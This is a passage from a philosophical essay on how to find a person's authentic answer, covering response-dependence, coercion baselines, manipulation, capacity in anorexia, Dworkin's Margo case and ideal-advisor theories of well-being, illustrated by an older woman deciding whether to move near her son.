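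"Normal" here means statistically normal, so the choice of observer doesn't depend on a test of accuracy. Wright takes the standard from people as they actually are, so on this account tomatoes would still be red if everyone became colour-blind, because they would look red to people with the colour vision that is normal now. This choice is partly conventional, since people with unusually fine colour vision could have been the standard instead. The choice seems to matter little as long as everyone uses the same standard.

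Shape works differently. A square table looks like a diamond from some angles, so the observer has to walk around it, and the table must keep its shape in the meantime. That condition assumes a fact about the table's shape. Several people could avoid the problem by looking from different sides at the same moment, but we would still trust a tape measurement over their judgements. We know only from experience that careful looking agrees with measurement. Judgements of shape are therefore evidence, and a questioner can choose the conditions for them as the curator did for Vera's.

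Wright also considered intentions, which are closer to what people usually want to know about one another. Someone who sincerely says that she intends to go shopping is normally right. She would have to understand what an intention is, be paying attention and not be deceiving herself. But self-deception can take any number of forms, so a condition that excludes all of them is another version of "whatever it takes". Wright therefore drops that condition and presumes that people aren't deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, such as repeatedly acting against what they say. The person's own judgement then settles what she intends, but later evidence can overturn it. He suggests treating "I mean addition by 'plus'" in the same way.

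### What values lack

Wright's method does not work for moral judgements. His example is the judgement that a remark was culpably insensitive. The judge should examine the speaker's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, and give the matter full attention. So far the conditions resemble those for colour. But a callous person could meet them all and see nothing wrong with the remark, so Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. Wright calls whether someone meets that condition "irreducibly, a moral question". The description of the conditions therefore relies on the kind of fact that the judge was supposed to determine.

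How common a view is doesn't determine whether it is correct. As Blackburn observed, if everyone came to think that maltreating animals was permissible, this would only show that people had become worse.

Choosing conditions by accuracy would still work for some of Ana's questions. If she wants to know whether moving would lower her yearly expenses, she can ask people who have already moved how accurate their estimates were and whether they made them in a hurry. But nobody has a set of moral questions whose answers are known without relying on anyone's moral judgement. A questioner could start with easy ones, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but Ana presumably answers those the same way whether she is rested or exhausted. Her answers therefore can't show which state to trust on a hard question, such as whether she owes it to her neighbour to stay. Careful habits of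 reasoning from science might help, although people learnt to trust those habits by checking the results. It is unclear what could provide the kind of check on Ana's answer about her neighbour that the people who saw the bird provided in Vera's case.

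## Excluding coercion, distraction and incapacity

A questioner who has no way to check Ana's answers about what is good or right can still leave her as she is, with her existing knowledge and values, and set aside only the answers that interference has spoiled. A signature given at gunpoint doesn't show what the signer wants, and we can say so without any view about what would be good for her. This approach lets the questioner identify the intended respondent without first deciding which answer is better, but only if he can recognise coercion, manipulation, distraction and incapacity without relying on a value judgement. That is much easier in some cases than in others.

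### Coercion and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with something that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A.
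4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make P's response less likely.

Threats can be hard to distinguish from offers because the two can have the same form. A robber will hurt a woman if and only if she keeps her purse, and a salesman will provide a holiday if and only if the customer pays. The usual test is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a *baseline*, the situation she would otherwise be in. People who keep their purses don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. People who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so the salesman is making an offer.

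Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two differ in his example of a slave-owner who beats a slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave loses nothing by refusing, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating and no slavery. Most people would say that the slave acts under coercion, which favours defining the baseline as what ought to happen.

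*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) takes a different example from the same essay, and this one favours the other baseline. A supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now demands that the addict also do something disagreeable. This is worse for the addict than what usually happens. But if the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, an addict who refuses and gets nothing is no worse off than he ought to be. Nozick still counted the proposal as a threat.

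| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A robber demands a woman's purse | Threat | Threat |
| A slave-owner will skip a beating if the slave does a task | Offer | Threat |
| A supplier adds a task to the price of an addict's dose | Threat | Offer |
| Ana's son, who visits every Sunday, will stop unless she moves | Threat | Depends on whether he owes her the visits |

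When what usually happens differs from what ought to happen, Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers what ought to happen and the addict prefers what usually happens, so both proposals count as threats. This gives plausible results but is awkward for anyone deciding which of a person's preferences to count, because the addict's preference for the usual sale presumably comes from his addiction, which a questioner might want to exclude as interference. Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preference in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would like to be paid without working and to have free electricity. On Gorr's view, an employer who threatens to dismiss a worker for shirking would therefore be coercing the worker.

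Alan Wertheimer chose a moral baseline in his 1987 book *Coercion*. On his account, P threatens Q if P says that refusing will leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, which usually means that P proposes to violate Q's rights. The threat coerces Q only if Q also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but would still have a reasonable alternative to committing murder. Both parts of the test require moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* add that Wertheimer accepted several baselines and chose between them according to what was at issue, which helps with hard cases but still requires someone to choose the baseline.

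*Payment in challenge studies* shows how easily the baseline can change without comment. It applies Wertheimer's test to paying research volunteers and concludes that payment could hardly be coercive, because it adds an option and people can still decline. But it states the first part of the test as leaving someone worse off than they would "otherwise be", rather than worse off than they ought to be. The two versions agree about an ordinary payment. They would disagree if a clinic that owed a patient free treatment, but routinely turned such patients away, offered to treat her if she joined a trial.

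Zimmerman objects to building morality into the definition of coercion. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether low wages coerce workers whose only alternative is starvation. The question matters to them because they think coercion would count against the system. If "coercion" meant a violation of rights, they would first have to settle what rights workers have, and by then it would hardly matter whether the wages were coercive. Similarly, a questioner who wanted to know what uncoerced workers thought about the fairness of their wages couldn't identify those workers until he knew whether the wages were fair.

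Zimmerman instead compares the proposal with what the recipient could have had if the proposer had not interfered. Suppose an employer offers a destitute woman on an island work for a pittance. If he has also stopped her from building a boat, his offer is coercive, because without his interference she could have left and found something better. This test also gives the right answer in the slave case, since the owner keeps the slave from leaving. But interference can be hard to identify. An employer who owns the only boat and refuses to lend it also keeps the woman on the island, and whether his refusal counts as interference seems to depend on whether he ought to lend it.

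Joel Feinberg defined coercion without a baseline, by how much pressure the victim feels. On his account, threatening to pat someone on the back coerces them if they are terrified of it, and a sufficiently tempting offer can also be coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these results as troubling. They are less troubling if the aim is to find out what someone believes. Someone terrified of a pat on the back may say anything to avoid it, so a sensible questioner would ignore her answer.

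How far the definition of coercion must rely on moral judgements depends on how the answer will be used. When Ana reports a fact, her answer serves as evidence, so the questioner only has to know whether she has a reason to say something she doesn't believe. A bribe or a legal threat could give her one. Consent is harder, because it changes what other people are permitted to do. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die may be under as much pressure as a robbery victim, but her consent is valid. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that people who define coercion without reference to morality can say that a robber and a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun are both using coercion. He adds that they often admit they need a value judgement to say when coercion makes consent invalid. So a questioner asking for consent can describe the pressure in neutral terms but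 needs a value judgement to decide whether to discard the answer.

A threat may also leave the person's preferences unchanged. Zimmerman points out that the robbery victim does what she most wants to do in the circumstances, but objects to having to choose between her money and her life. If Ana says "yes" because her son will otherwise stop visiting, she may be accurately reporting that she would rather move and see him than stay and not see him. The questioner can then ask whether she would move if her son was going to visit anyway. The questioner can separate these two questions without a baseline, but needs one to say which of them should decide whether she sells the house.

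### Manipulation

Ana's son could also nag her, exaggerate how dangerous the stairs are, make her feel guilty, or get her to doubt her own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics like these as typical examples of manipulation, which people usually distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion. Joseph Raz said that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way she makes decisions or forms preferences. Manipulation is therefore a bigger problem for a questioner than coercion, because a more precise question won't undo it.

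Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators can work through a person's reasoning, contrary to the common view that they bypass it. Subliminal advertising would bypass it, if it worked as well as people imagine. In Gorin's example, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The voters infer that he shares their values and therefore vote for him. He has manipulated them, but his plan works only because they can reason.

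Gorin accepts that many manipulators make reasoning work badly rather than bypass it. In one of his examples, a doctor wants a very ill woman of ninety to refuse a treatment that he considers futile. He tells her that 10% of patients die from it, knowing that she would accept it if he said that 90% survive. But Gorin argues that manipulation doesn't always damage reasoning. In another example, a man stands to inherit money from his cousin, who believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. The man intends his cousin to take his own life, so he gives him the best arguments for atheism, all of which an honest philosopher might have used. The cousin thinks carefully about them and then takes his own life.

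Gorin also describes a doctor who uses the same trick with percentages to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her own considered judgement. A rule that excluded every manipulated answer would exclude hers, even though it is closer to what she thinks when she is well than the answer she would have given without the doctor's help.

If we widen the account of manipulation to cover every non-rational influence, it includes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of graphic pictures warning about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Neither gives people much new information, but most people wouldn't call either manipulation.

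Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers the doctor's choice of percentages but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Other philosophers say that the manipulator hides his intentions, not the influence. That doesn't cover all nagging either, because a teenager who nags for a phone is open about wanting one.

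Another approach is to look at the manipulator's state of mind. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard, or in the wrong way, to influence what others do. But someone who keeps giving good arguments after being asked to stop has the same fault without manipulating anyone. Manipulation may also occur without any bad intention. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* discusses a website whose design steers its users even though no one at the company intended this. The philosopher Klenk therefore defines manipulation as careless influence, where the influencer doesn't care whether his method shows people real reasons to do what he wants.

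The influencer's intent matters when we decide whether to blame him, but we can infer little from it about the answer. If Ana hears only the death rate for an operation, it will affect her decision in the same way whether the doctor chose that figure to scare her or picked it at random. The doctor has to present the figures in some order, so there may be no neutral way to ask. A questioner could put the question both ways, but if her answers differ, he learns only that her preference is unstable, not which answer to use.

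Robert Noggle's 1996 account fits more of the cases. He holds that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. If Ana's son has exaggerated the danger of the stairs, the questioner can simply correct him. But if he has made her feel guilty about staying so far from her grandchildren, whether he manipulated her depends on whether guilt is appropriate. That depends on what she owes her family, which may be what the questioner was asking her.

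Some philosophers think a general definition is unnecessary. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the particular feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether it is a problem. This would probably work well in the case of Ana's son. The questioner could consider the false statements, the nagging and the guilt separately, and he would find that only the false statements are likely to be accepted by everyone as a reason to distrust Ana's answer.

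### Distraction and strong emotion

We can recognize simple distraction without a moral theory. If a ringing phone makes Ana lose track of the question, she hasn't answered it, and the questioner can check this by asking her to repeat the options. Distraction is harder to identify when her mind wanders to something connected with the decision. Suppose that while she goes through the costs, she keeps thinking about the apple trees she planted when her son was born. Noggle would say that her attention falls short of its standard if too much of it goes to something less relevant. But whether the trees are less relevant than the heating bills is part of what she has to decide.

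The usual argument for asking people when they are calm is that strong emotions distort judgement. In one of Gorin's examples, officials frighten the public before they propose a new security law, so that citizens give too much weight to safety. Frightened people may also make the factual error of overestimating the chance of an attack, which anyone can check against the records. Giving safety too much weight is a different kind of error, and identifying it requires a view about how much weight safety deserves.

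It isn't obvious that a calm answer should always count for more than an emotional one. Suppose Ana's close friend and next-door neighbour dies, and at the funeral Ana says she will never leave the street. A month later, when she is calm, she says she might as well go. She can now think about several things at once, which is a reason to prefer the later answer. But grief may have made her notice how much she cares about the people around her, and she may since have stopped thinking about them. Anger can also make people notice things, as when a woman who has put up with her brother's insults for years loses her temper and realises how badly he treats her.

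Asking the person herself which state of mind should count doesn't settle the matter, because she has to answer from one of the states whose authority is in doubt. When Ana is calm, she may say that she got carried away at the funeral, but at the funeral she may have thought that she usually goes through life without noticing what matters. Being calm can also make it harder to imagine a strong feeling. In the experiment on snacks, people who had just eaten chose differently for a hungry afternoon than hungry people did.

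Ana still has a practical reason to wait until she is calm, because she can't easily get the house back once she sells it, and she will spend most of the years afterwards in an ordinary mood. This reason doesn't assume that calm people see their values more clearly. The questioner can also remind Ana of what she said at the funeral and see whether it still matters to her. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the woman with the rude brother. Whether he has wronged her doesn't depend on how she will feel on most days, so a calm week is no reason to think her anger was mistaken.

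### Capacity and anorexia

Doctors have to decide whether to act on a patient's refusal before philosophers have defined a sound state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, medical ethicists roughly agree that doctors must defer to patients who have enough mental capacity to decide about their own care. Clinicians usually assess capacity by looking for four abilities. The most widely used tool is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview in which the clinician explains the patient's condition and the treatment options and then asks questions. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* gives the range of scores for each ability.

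| Ability | What the patient has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the facts about the condition, the treatment and its risks | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | Recognise that these facts apply to them | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and their consequences | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision | 0–2 |

*Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* explains that clinicians use the interview to assess how a patient decides, not what they decide. A patient can refuse life-saving treatment and still get full marks. This is a serious attempt to exclude incapacity without judging the answer. But the manual has no pass mark or total score, so someone has to decide whether a patient who understands everything but scores 2 out of 4 for appreciation has capacity. That is a value judgement, because it involves weighing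 the harm of overriding a competent person against the harm of letting an incompetent one refuse help.

Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed patients with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict their food to a dangerous extent, and found that some of them passed a standard test of capacity while holding values that clinicians attributed to the illness. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* describes several ways the illness may impair competence. Patients may feel that it is part of their identity, or come to value being thin more than being alive. They may also want to recover but be unable to choose recovery, or to act on that choice.

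These problems differ in how much a clinician has to assume to recognise them. *First, do no harm* reports that patients with anorexia are often good at listing the risks of refusing treatment but fail to see that the risks apply to them. This is a factual mistake that the appreciation questions are meant to detect. If a patient wants to recover but can't act on that wish, the clinician can appeal to it. But a patient may know that she could die, accept that the risk applies to her, and still prefer being thin. She has made no factual mistake, and the four abilities give no grounds for setting her answer aside.

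*A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes the dispute over whether patients with anorexia have the capacity to make decisions about it. Some clinicians argue that standard tests miss "pathological values" and so overlook people who lack capacity. Critics reply that these clinicians often reason in a circle, inferring from the anorexia itself that the patient can't decide about it. This is hard to avoid if the only evidence that a value is pathological is that people with anorexia hold it.

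Looking at what caused a value does not get us out of the circle. If the patient began to value thinness when she became ill, and would stop if she recovered, the illness is probably responsible, and researchers could test this. But illness and loss often change what people value in ways that nobody wants to discount. A man who cares less about his career after a heart attack may have learnt something. To treat his new value as an insight and the patient's as a symptom, we have to judge that caring less about work is reasonable and that caring more about thinness than life is not. Most people do judge this, with good reason, but they are judging the values themselves rather than their causes. Experiments on the "true self" also suggest that people tend to see whatever they approve of in someone as part of who that person really is.

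*Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. With the MacCAT-T, the numbers were 43 and 25. These results are strong evidence against the claim that nobody with anorexia can decide about treatment. They are weaker evidence about pathological values and don't show how common those are. The two methods may not have picked out the same women, even though the totals are similar, and neither method can detect whether a woman judged to have full capacity holds a value only because she is ill.

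According to *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, compulsory psychiatric treatment is justifiable only if the patient's capacity is impaired and nothing less intrusive would prevent severe danger. Clinicians who count a patient's value as a symptom may treat her against her will, but if they count it as her own, they may have to let her die of an illness from which she could have recovered.

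### Margo and her earlier wishes

Dementia can also create a conflict between answers given years apart. In 1993 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman called Margo, who had severe dementia and always seemed cheerful. He imagined that, while still competent, she had signed an *advance directive* (instructions about her future medical care) refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she later got pneumonia. Antibiotics would easily cure her, and she would die without them.

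Dworkin thought that doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, which people satisfy by enjoying something, from critical interests, which concern what makes their life as a whole a good one. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, illustrates experiential interests with a casual golfer who enjoys the game. People who don't enjoy golf aren't making a mistake, and their lives are no worse for it. But people can be wrong about their critical interests, and are worse off if those interests go unmet. Dworkin generally gave critical interests priority. On his view, the competent Margo had critical interests in how her life should end, and the present Margo can no longer form any. He concluded that respecting her autonomy and acting in her best interests both require doctors to withhold the antibiotics. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the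 Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* says that for Dworkin, ignoring what Margo had decided would be crueller than letting her die, even though letting her die may look cruel.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser defended Margo as she is now, and much of her objection concerns Dworkin's distinction between the two kinds of interest. If Margo's contentment matters in its own right, it is unclear why an opinion she no longer remembers should outweigh it. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that Dworkin underestimates people with dementia. She denies that they have lost the ability to generate critical interests and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. In her view, the important question is whether a patient can still value things. Her argument is most persuasive for someone who has forgotten a great deal but still cares about, say, being useful to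 others. It is less clear that it helps Margo, whom Dworkin describes as enjoying herself without such concerns.

The standard test of capacity would favour the earlier Margo, since the present one could hardly explain her options or compare them. But the test shows only that she can't make the decision, not that her enjoyment is worth less than it was or that her earlier self had the right to give it up. The earlier Margo was also writing about a condition she had never been in, and may have imagined it as more frightening than it turned out to be. Dworkin's description, though, leaves out the confusion and anxiety that often come with the early stages of dementia, so his example of a cheerful Margo favours those who would treat her.

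Margo's directive and her present cheerfulness may not address the same question. In the directive, she said how she wanted her life to end. Her cheerfulness shows that she is enjoying the day, which she can do without having any view about how her life should end. Someone who follows the directive and someone who gives her antibiotics could agree about everything she has said and felt, and disagree only about what matters more. BMJ's *Advance directives in dementia care* (2024) reports that the debate between the "then self" and the "now self" continues after thirty years. Hall's *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm* discusses a court case, *Bentley v Maplewood Seniors Care Society*, that raises the question of whether a former self can ever overrule a present one with dementia.

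### Answers that people take back

Removing the suspected interference and asking again can avoid many of these disputes. If Ana takes back her "yes" once her son has left, the questioner can discard it because she has rejected it herself. He can do the same if she was drunk, misheard the question or believed a lie about the stairs, and changes her answer once she is sober or knows the facts. People who disagree about almost everything else tend to agree about these exclusions, because Ana uses the same values to give the new answer and to reject the old one. But the new answer may also be the result of pressure, for example if a neighbour has been pressing her to stay.

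Asking Ana again doesn't help if the influence has changed what she wants. If her son's guilt trip has worked, she may sincerely say that he was right to bring it up, and the questioner then has to decide whether her guilt is appropriate. A patient who recovers from anorexia may be glad that doctors overrode her refusal of treatment, but the treatment also changed her values, so her gratitude doesn't prove that the refusal wasn't hers. Margo won't recover, so nobody will be able to ask her afterwards. To exclude an answer in these cases, a questioner has to rely on a baseline that others can reasonably reject, such as a view about what a mother owes her son, which values belong to an illness, or which part of a life should govern the rest.

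Even when everyone agrees about what to exclude, Ana may still not know enough to answer well. With her son out of the room, after a good night's sleep and with no one misleading her, she might say "no" only because she has no idea what living near him would be like.

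## Giving the respondent full information

The questioner corrects for ignorance by adding information to Ana's state of mind, rather than by removing something from it, as with interference. Lack of knowledge can lead people to want something that would be bad for them, or not to want something that would be good for them, and Sobel gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail. A man has no wish to eat pineapple, but would love it if he tried it. Neither of them need be drunk, frightened or under pressure.

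Many philosophers deal with such cases by *idealisation*, which means replacing the actual respondent with a hypothetical one who is better in some respect. The usual improvement is *full information*, or knowledge of every relevant fact, including what each option would be like to live through. The theories differ in detail, but most of them come close to one formula:

x is good for A if and only if A, under conditions C, would want x for the actual A.

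Here A is a person and C describes the informed state of mind. The formula concerns what benefits A, so it doesn't cover what A owes to other people. Its defenders usually hold that the informed answer makes something beneficial to A, and isn't just evidence that it is. Sobel traces the approach back to John Stuart Mill, who held that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them.

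Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows that C tends to grow as philosophers think of further ways to go wrong. Someone may want a strong drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so C has to include the facts about the drug. She may also need to know about the alternatives and be clever enough to understand what she learns. To choose between two films, she needs to know how each would affect her, which Shemmer thinks only someone who had experienced both could know. She must also reason correctly from her aims to the means. By this stage, the person in C has experienced every life open to her and may have little in common with the person whose good is in question.

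### Sidgwick's foresight and Brandt's therapy

Henry Sidgwick set out an early version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874 and later editions). On this version, a person's good on the whole is what they would now want on the whole if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Ana would have to trace what follows from selling, staying, and every other option, such as letting the house for a year. Imagination matters because people can know a fact without being much affected by it, as happened with future hunger in the Amsterdam snack experiment.

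Sidgwick noticed that this definition refers only to facts, some actual and some hypothetical, and includes no value judgement. He found it unsatisfactory because he thought the ordinary idea of a person's good includes the thought that the person ought to pursue it.

A century later, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, a process in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. The person need not be omniscient, because the relevant facts are only those available through the science and public evidence of their own time. Brandt excluded praise, blame, rewards and the prestige of a therapist from the process, because these could change a desire without teaching the person anything.

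Brandt relied on psychological theories of learning to explain why this would work. Suppose a dog bit a boy when he was four, and he has avoided dogs ever since. As an adult, he repeatedly pictures how placid the dogs he meets are, and the old association weakens. If his aversion would disappear in this way, it is irrational in Brandt's sense.

Some desires would survive full information, however badly they began. A craving for status formed in childhood may persist whatever facts the person learns, and it then passes the test. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, mentions a harder case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, about an anorexic whose preferences are perfectly coherent and who can't stand being plump enough to stay alive. If she already knows that she will die and has pictured it clearly, cognitive psychotherapy has nothing to add. Full information therefore doesn't settle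 the dispute about whether a patient's value belongs to her or to her illness.

### Lewis on wanting to want

People sometimes want things they would rather not want. David Lewis gave the example of a thoughtful addict who wants his drug but hates wanting it. The addict desires the drug without valuing it. Lewis therefore held that valuing something is desiring to desire it.

Lewis presented the account in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), a symposium of three papers. Dispositional theories explain value through people's disposition to take a favourable attitude under suitable conditions. In the summary accompanying the 2009 online edition, Lewis says roughly that values are what we are disposed to value, then adds that the conditions must be ideal. He thinks conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question.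 To find out whether a quiet life is a value, people should imagine in detail how things would be with it and without it, and then see whether they want to want it.

Lewis thought this matched what people already do. As Sobel reports the argument, people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully and assume that this improves their judgement.

In his paper in the same symposium, Michael Smith discusses a second gap between valuing and wanting. The philosopher Michael Stocker had pointed out that people who are ill, exhausted or in despair can see that something is good and still not want it. Smith thinks such people are irrational, because these conditions would not interfere with the desires of a perfectly rational agent. Such a gap may explain Ana's second answer. When she came home from hospital, she may have thought that living near her son would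 be good but lacked the energy to want it.

### Railton's traveller

Three years before Lewis's paper, Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) described an informed person who gives advice. A is the actual person. A+ is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, no failures in reasoning from ends to means, and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history, along with the relevant laws of nature. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Writers now call a figure like A+ an *ideal advisor*.

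Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, and what will happen if Lonnie doesn't drink them. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton uses this difference to argue that a person's good can explain events. Tad recovers because his wants fit his interests, and Lonnie could not have recovered merely by believing that his own wants fit his interests.

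The role of the advisor's answer is less clear. Railton holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make it true that he has an interest in clear liquids, and that the advisor wants what he wants because of those facts. He compares the advisor to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and gives a certain event a probability of one fifth. The physicist's opinion doesn't cause the uranium to behave as it does. The advisor is like a witness in that his response depends on facts that were there first, but it does more than report them. The same bodily facts could equally be the basis for a list of ways to make Lonnie feel worse, and they qualify as his interest because an informed Lonnie would respond to them with a certain want.

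| Theory | What the respondent has | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Accurate foresight of every option's consequences, felt in imagination | What they would now want on the whole |
| Brandt | Repeated and vivid exposure to the available facts | The desires that survive |
| Lewis | The fullest imaginative acquaintance | What they would want to want |
| Railton | Complete knowledge of self and circumstances, and faultless means-end reasoning | What they would want their actual self to want in that self's place |

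### Why the informed person has to give advice

Suppose Ana could spend a trial month in her son's town. This seems a good idea because she doesn't know what living there is like. But under conditions C she would already know, so she would have no use for the month. A formula based on what the informed Ana would want for herself therefore implies that the trial would not benefit the actual Ana.

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope named the general mistake the *conditional fallacy*. Someone commits it by explaining a statement in terms of what would happen if a certain condition held, while overlooking that the condition could itself change whether the statement was true. The chameleon that turns green when the light goes on is one example. Ana's case is another, because learning about the town removes her need to learn about it. Railton noticed that his own theory could face this difficulty.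 A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to have more. Asking A+ for advice separates what he wants for A from what he wants for himself.

Michael Smith illustrated the difference with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. A fully rational version of him wouldn't be angry, so he would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tries to do the same, he will lose control when he gets within reach of his opponent and hit him. If asked for advice, the rational version would take the anger into account and tell him to leave the court at once. People with a weakness often have to do things that someone without it would have no reason to do.

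Robert Johnson argued in 1999 that if an ideal advisor determines what reasons a person has, some of those reasons may be unable to motivate him. He imagined a man who has the delusion that he is James Bond and who plainly has a reason to see a psychiatrist. To appreciate that reason, the man would have to stop believing he was Bond, and then he would no longer have it. His ideal advisor can recommend the psychiatrist, but the man could never reach the same conclusion by reasoning correctly about himself. This matters to philosophers such as Bernard Williams, who think a reason must be capable of motivating the person who has it, at least after proper deliberation. Sobel gives up that requirement and accepts that some reasons can't do this. Giving it up seems sensible in the deluded man's case, but it weakens one attraction of starting from people's desires, which was that what was good for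 people would be able to motivate them.

### What guides the advice

Ideal advisors need some basis for turning knowledge into advice. Shemmer compares them to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's want reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. An advisor might likewise want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. Presumably he is meant to wish his actual self well, but that means wanting what is good for his actual self, and the theory was supposed to explain what "good for" someone means.

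Railton could reply that A+ has to imagine being in A's place himself. If he recommends hard work, he is recommending it for a life he would have to live. This makes indifference less likely, although someone can want hardship for himself, for instance out of guilt.

A+ may also find it hard to put himself in A's place. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach was unworkable, and one of his worries was how the advisor would see the actual person. Most people dread severe brain damage, and some would rather die. An advisor used to limitless knowledge might feel the same way about returning to an ordinary mind, and want his actual self to be dead. It would be absurd to conclude that death was good for an ordinary contented person. Railton admits that it may be psychologically impossible for A+ to set his own situation aside. He treats this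 as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences can alter them, and calls for a theory of how large the disturbance is. But investigators would need some independent access to what they were measuring. They can allow for the heat that a thermometer adds, but they have no independent way to find out what A+ would want if becoming A+ had not changed him.

In Shemmer's most interesting example, the advisor undergoes a different sort of change. He converts to a religion while learning everything, though the facts permit the conversion without requiring it. He now wants his actual self to convert as well, but the actual self has had none of the experiences that led to the conversion and would be unreasonable to convert merely because he was told to. Shemmer proposes that an advisor may give only advice that he could justify to someone the actual person has good reason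 to trust. This rules out the advice to convert, and it gives the advisor a standard that doesn't already mention well-being. Shemmer argues, however, that the remaining advice no longer matches what people ordinarily count as part of someone's good. That is a serious problem for a theory meant to say what someone's good is.

### Several lives in one mind

Choosing between flavours of ice cream is an easy case for full information. Someone can try licorice, try peach and say which he prefers, because eating one doesn't turn him into a different person. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, uses this example to explain why Rosati thinks choosing between lives is different. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others requires sensibilities that an obtuse person has stifled, while appreciating a life of determined obtuseness from within requires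 lacking them. An advisor who could do both would be so changeable that he would have no settled character with which to prefer either.

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) starts from the attractive idea that we could judge our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. Sobel had raised a difficulty for this idea the year before by asking how the advisor would get the information. One method is to give him reports. A report can tell Ana that she will see her grandchildren on most afternoons, but it can't fully convey what the hundredth afternoon is like to a woman who has lived alone for years. The other is to let the advisor live through each life in turn.

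If the advisor lives the lives one after another, memories of earlier lives can change later ones. This matters because some lives depend on not having known anything else. Sobel's example was an Amish life in which the person is unaware of most of what the wider society offers. Someone who remembers living in a city can't experience that life. The advisor could forget each life before starting the next, so that each is experienced as it is by the person who actually lives it, and recover all the memories at the end.

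A respondent who has lived each of his possible futures still has to rank them. Suppose Ana lives both of hers. She would become fond of a noisy household if she moved near her son, and she would come to prize her privacy if she stayed. Afterwards she can recall both lives and rate each from 0 to 10 using either set of tastes.

| Tastes that Ana judges with | Life near her son | Life in her house |
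|---|---|---|
| Those she would form near her son | 9 | 6 |
| Those she would form in her house | 3 | 7 |

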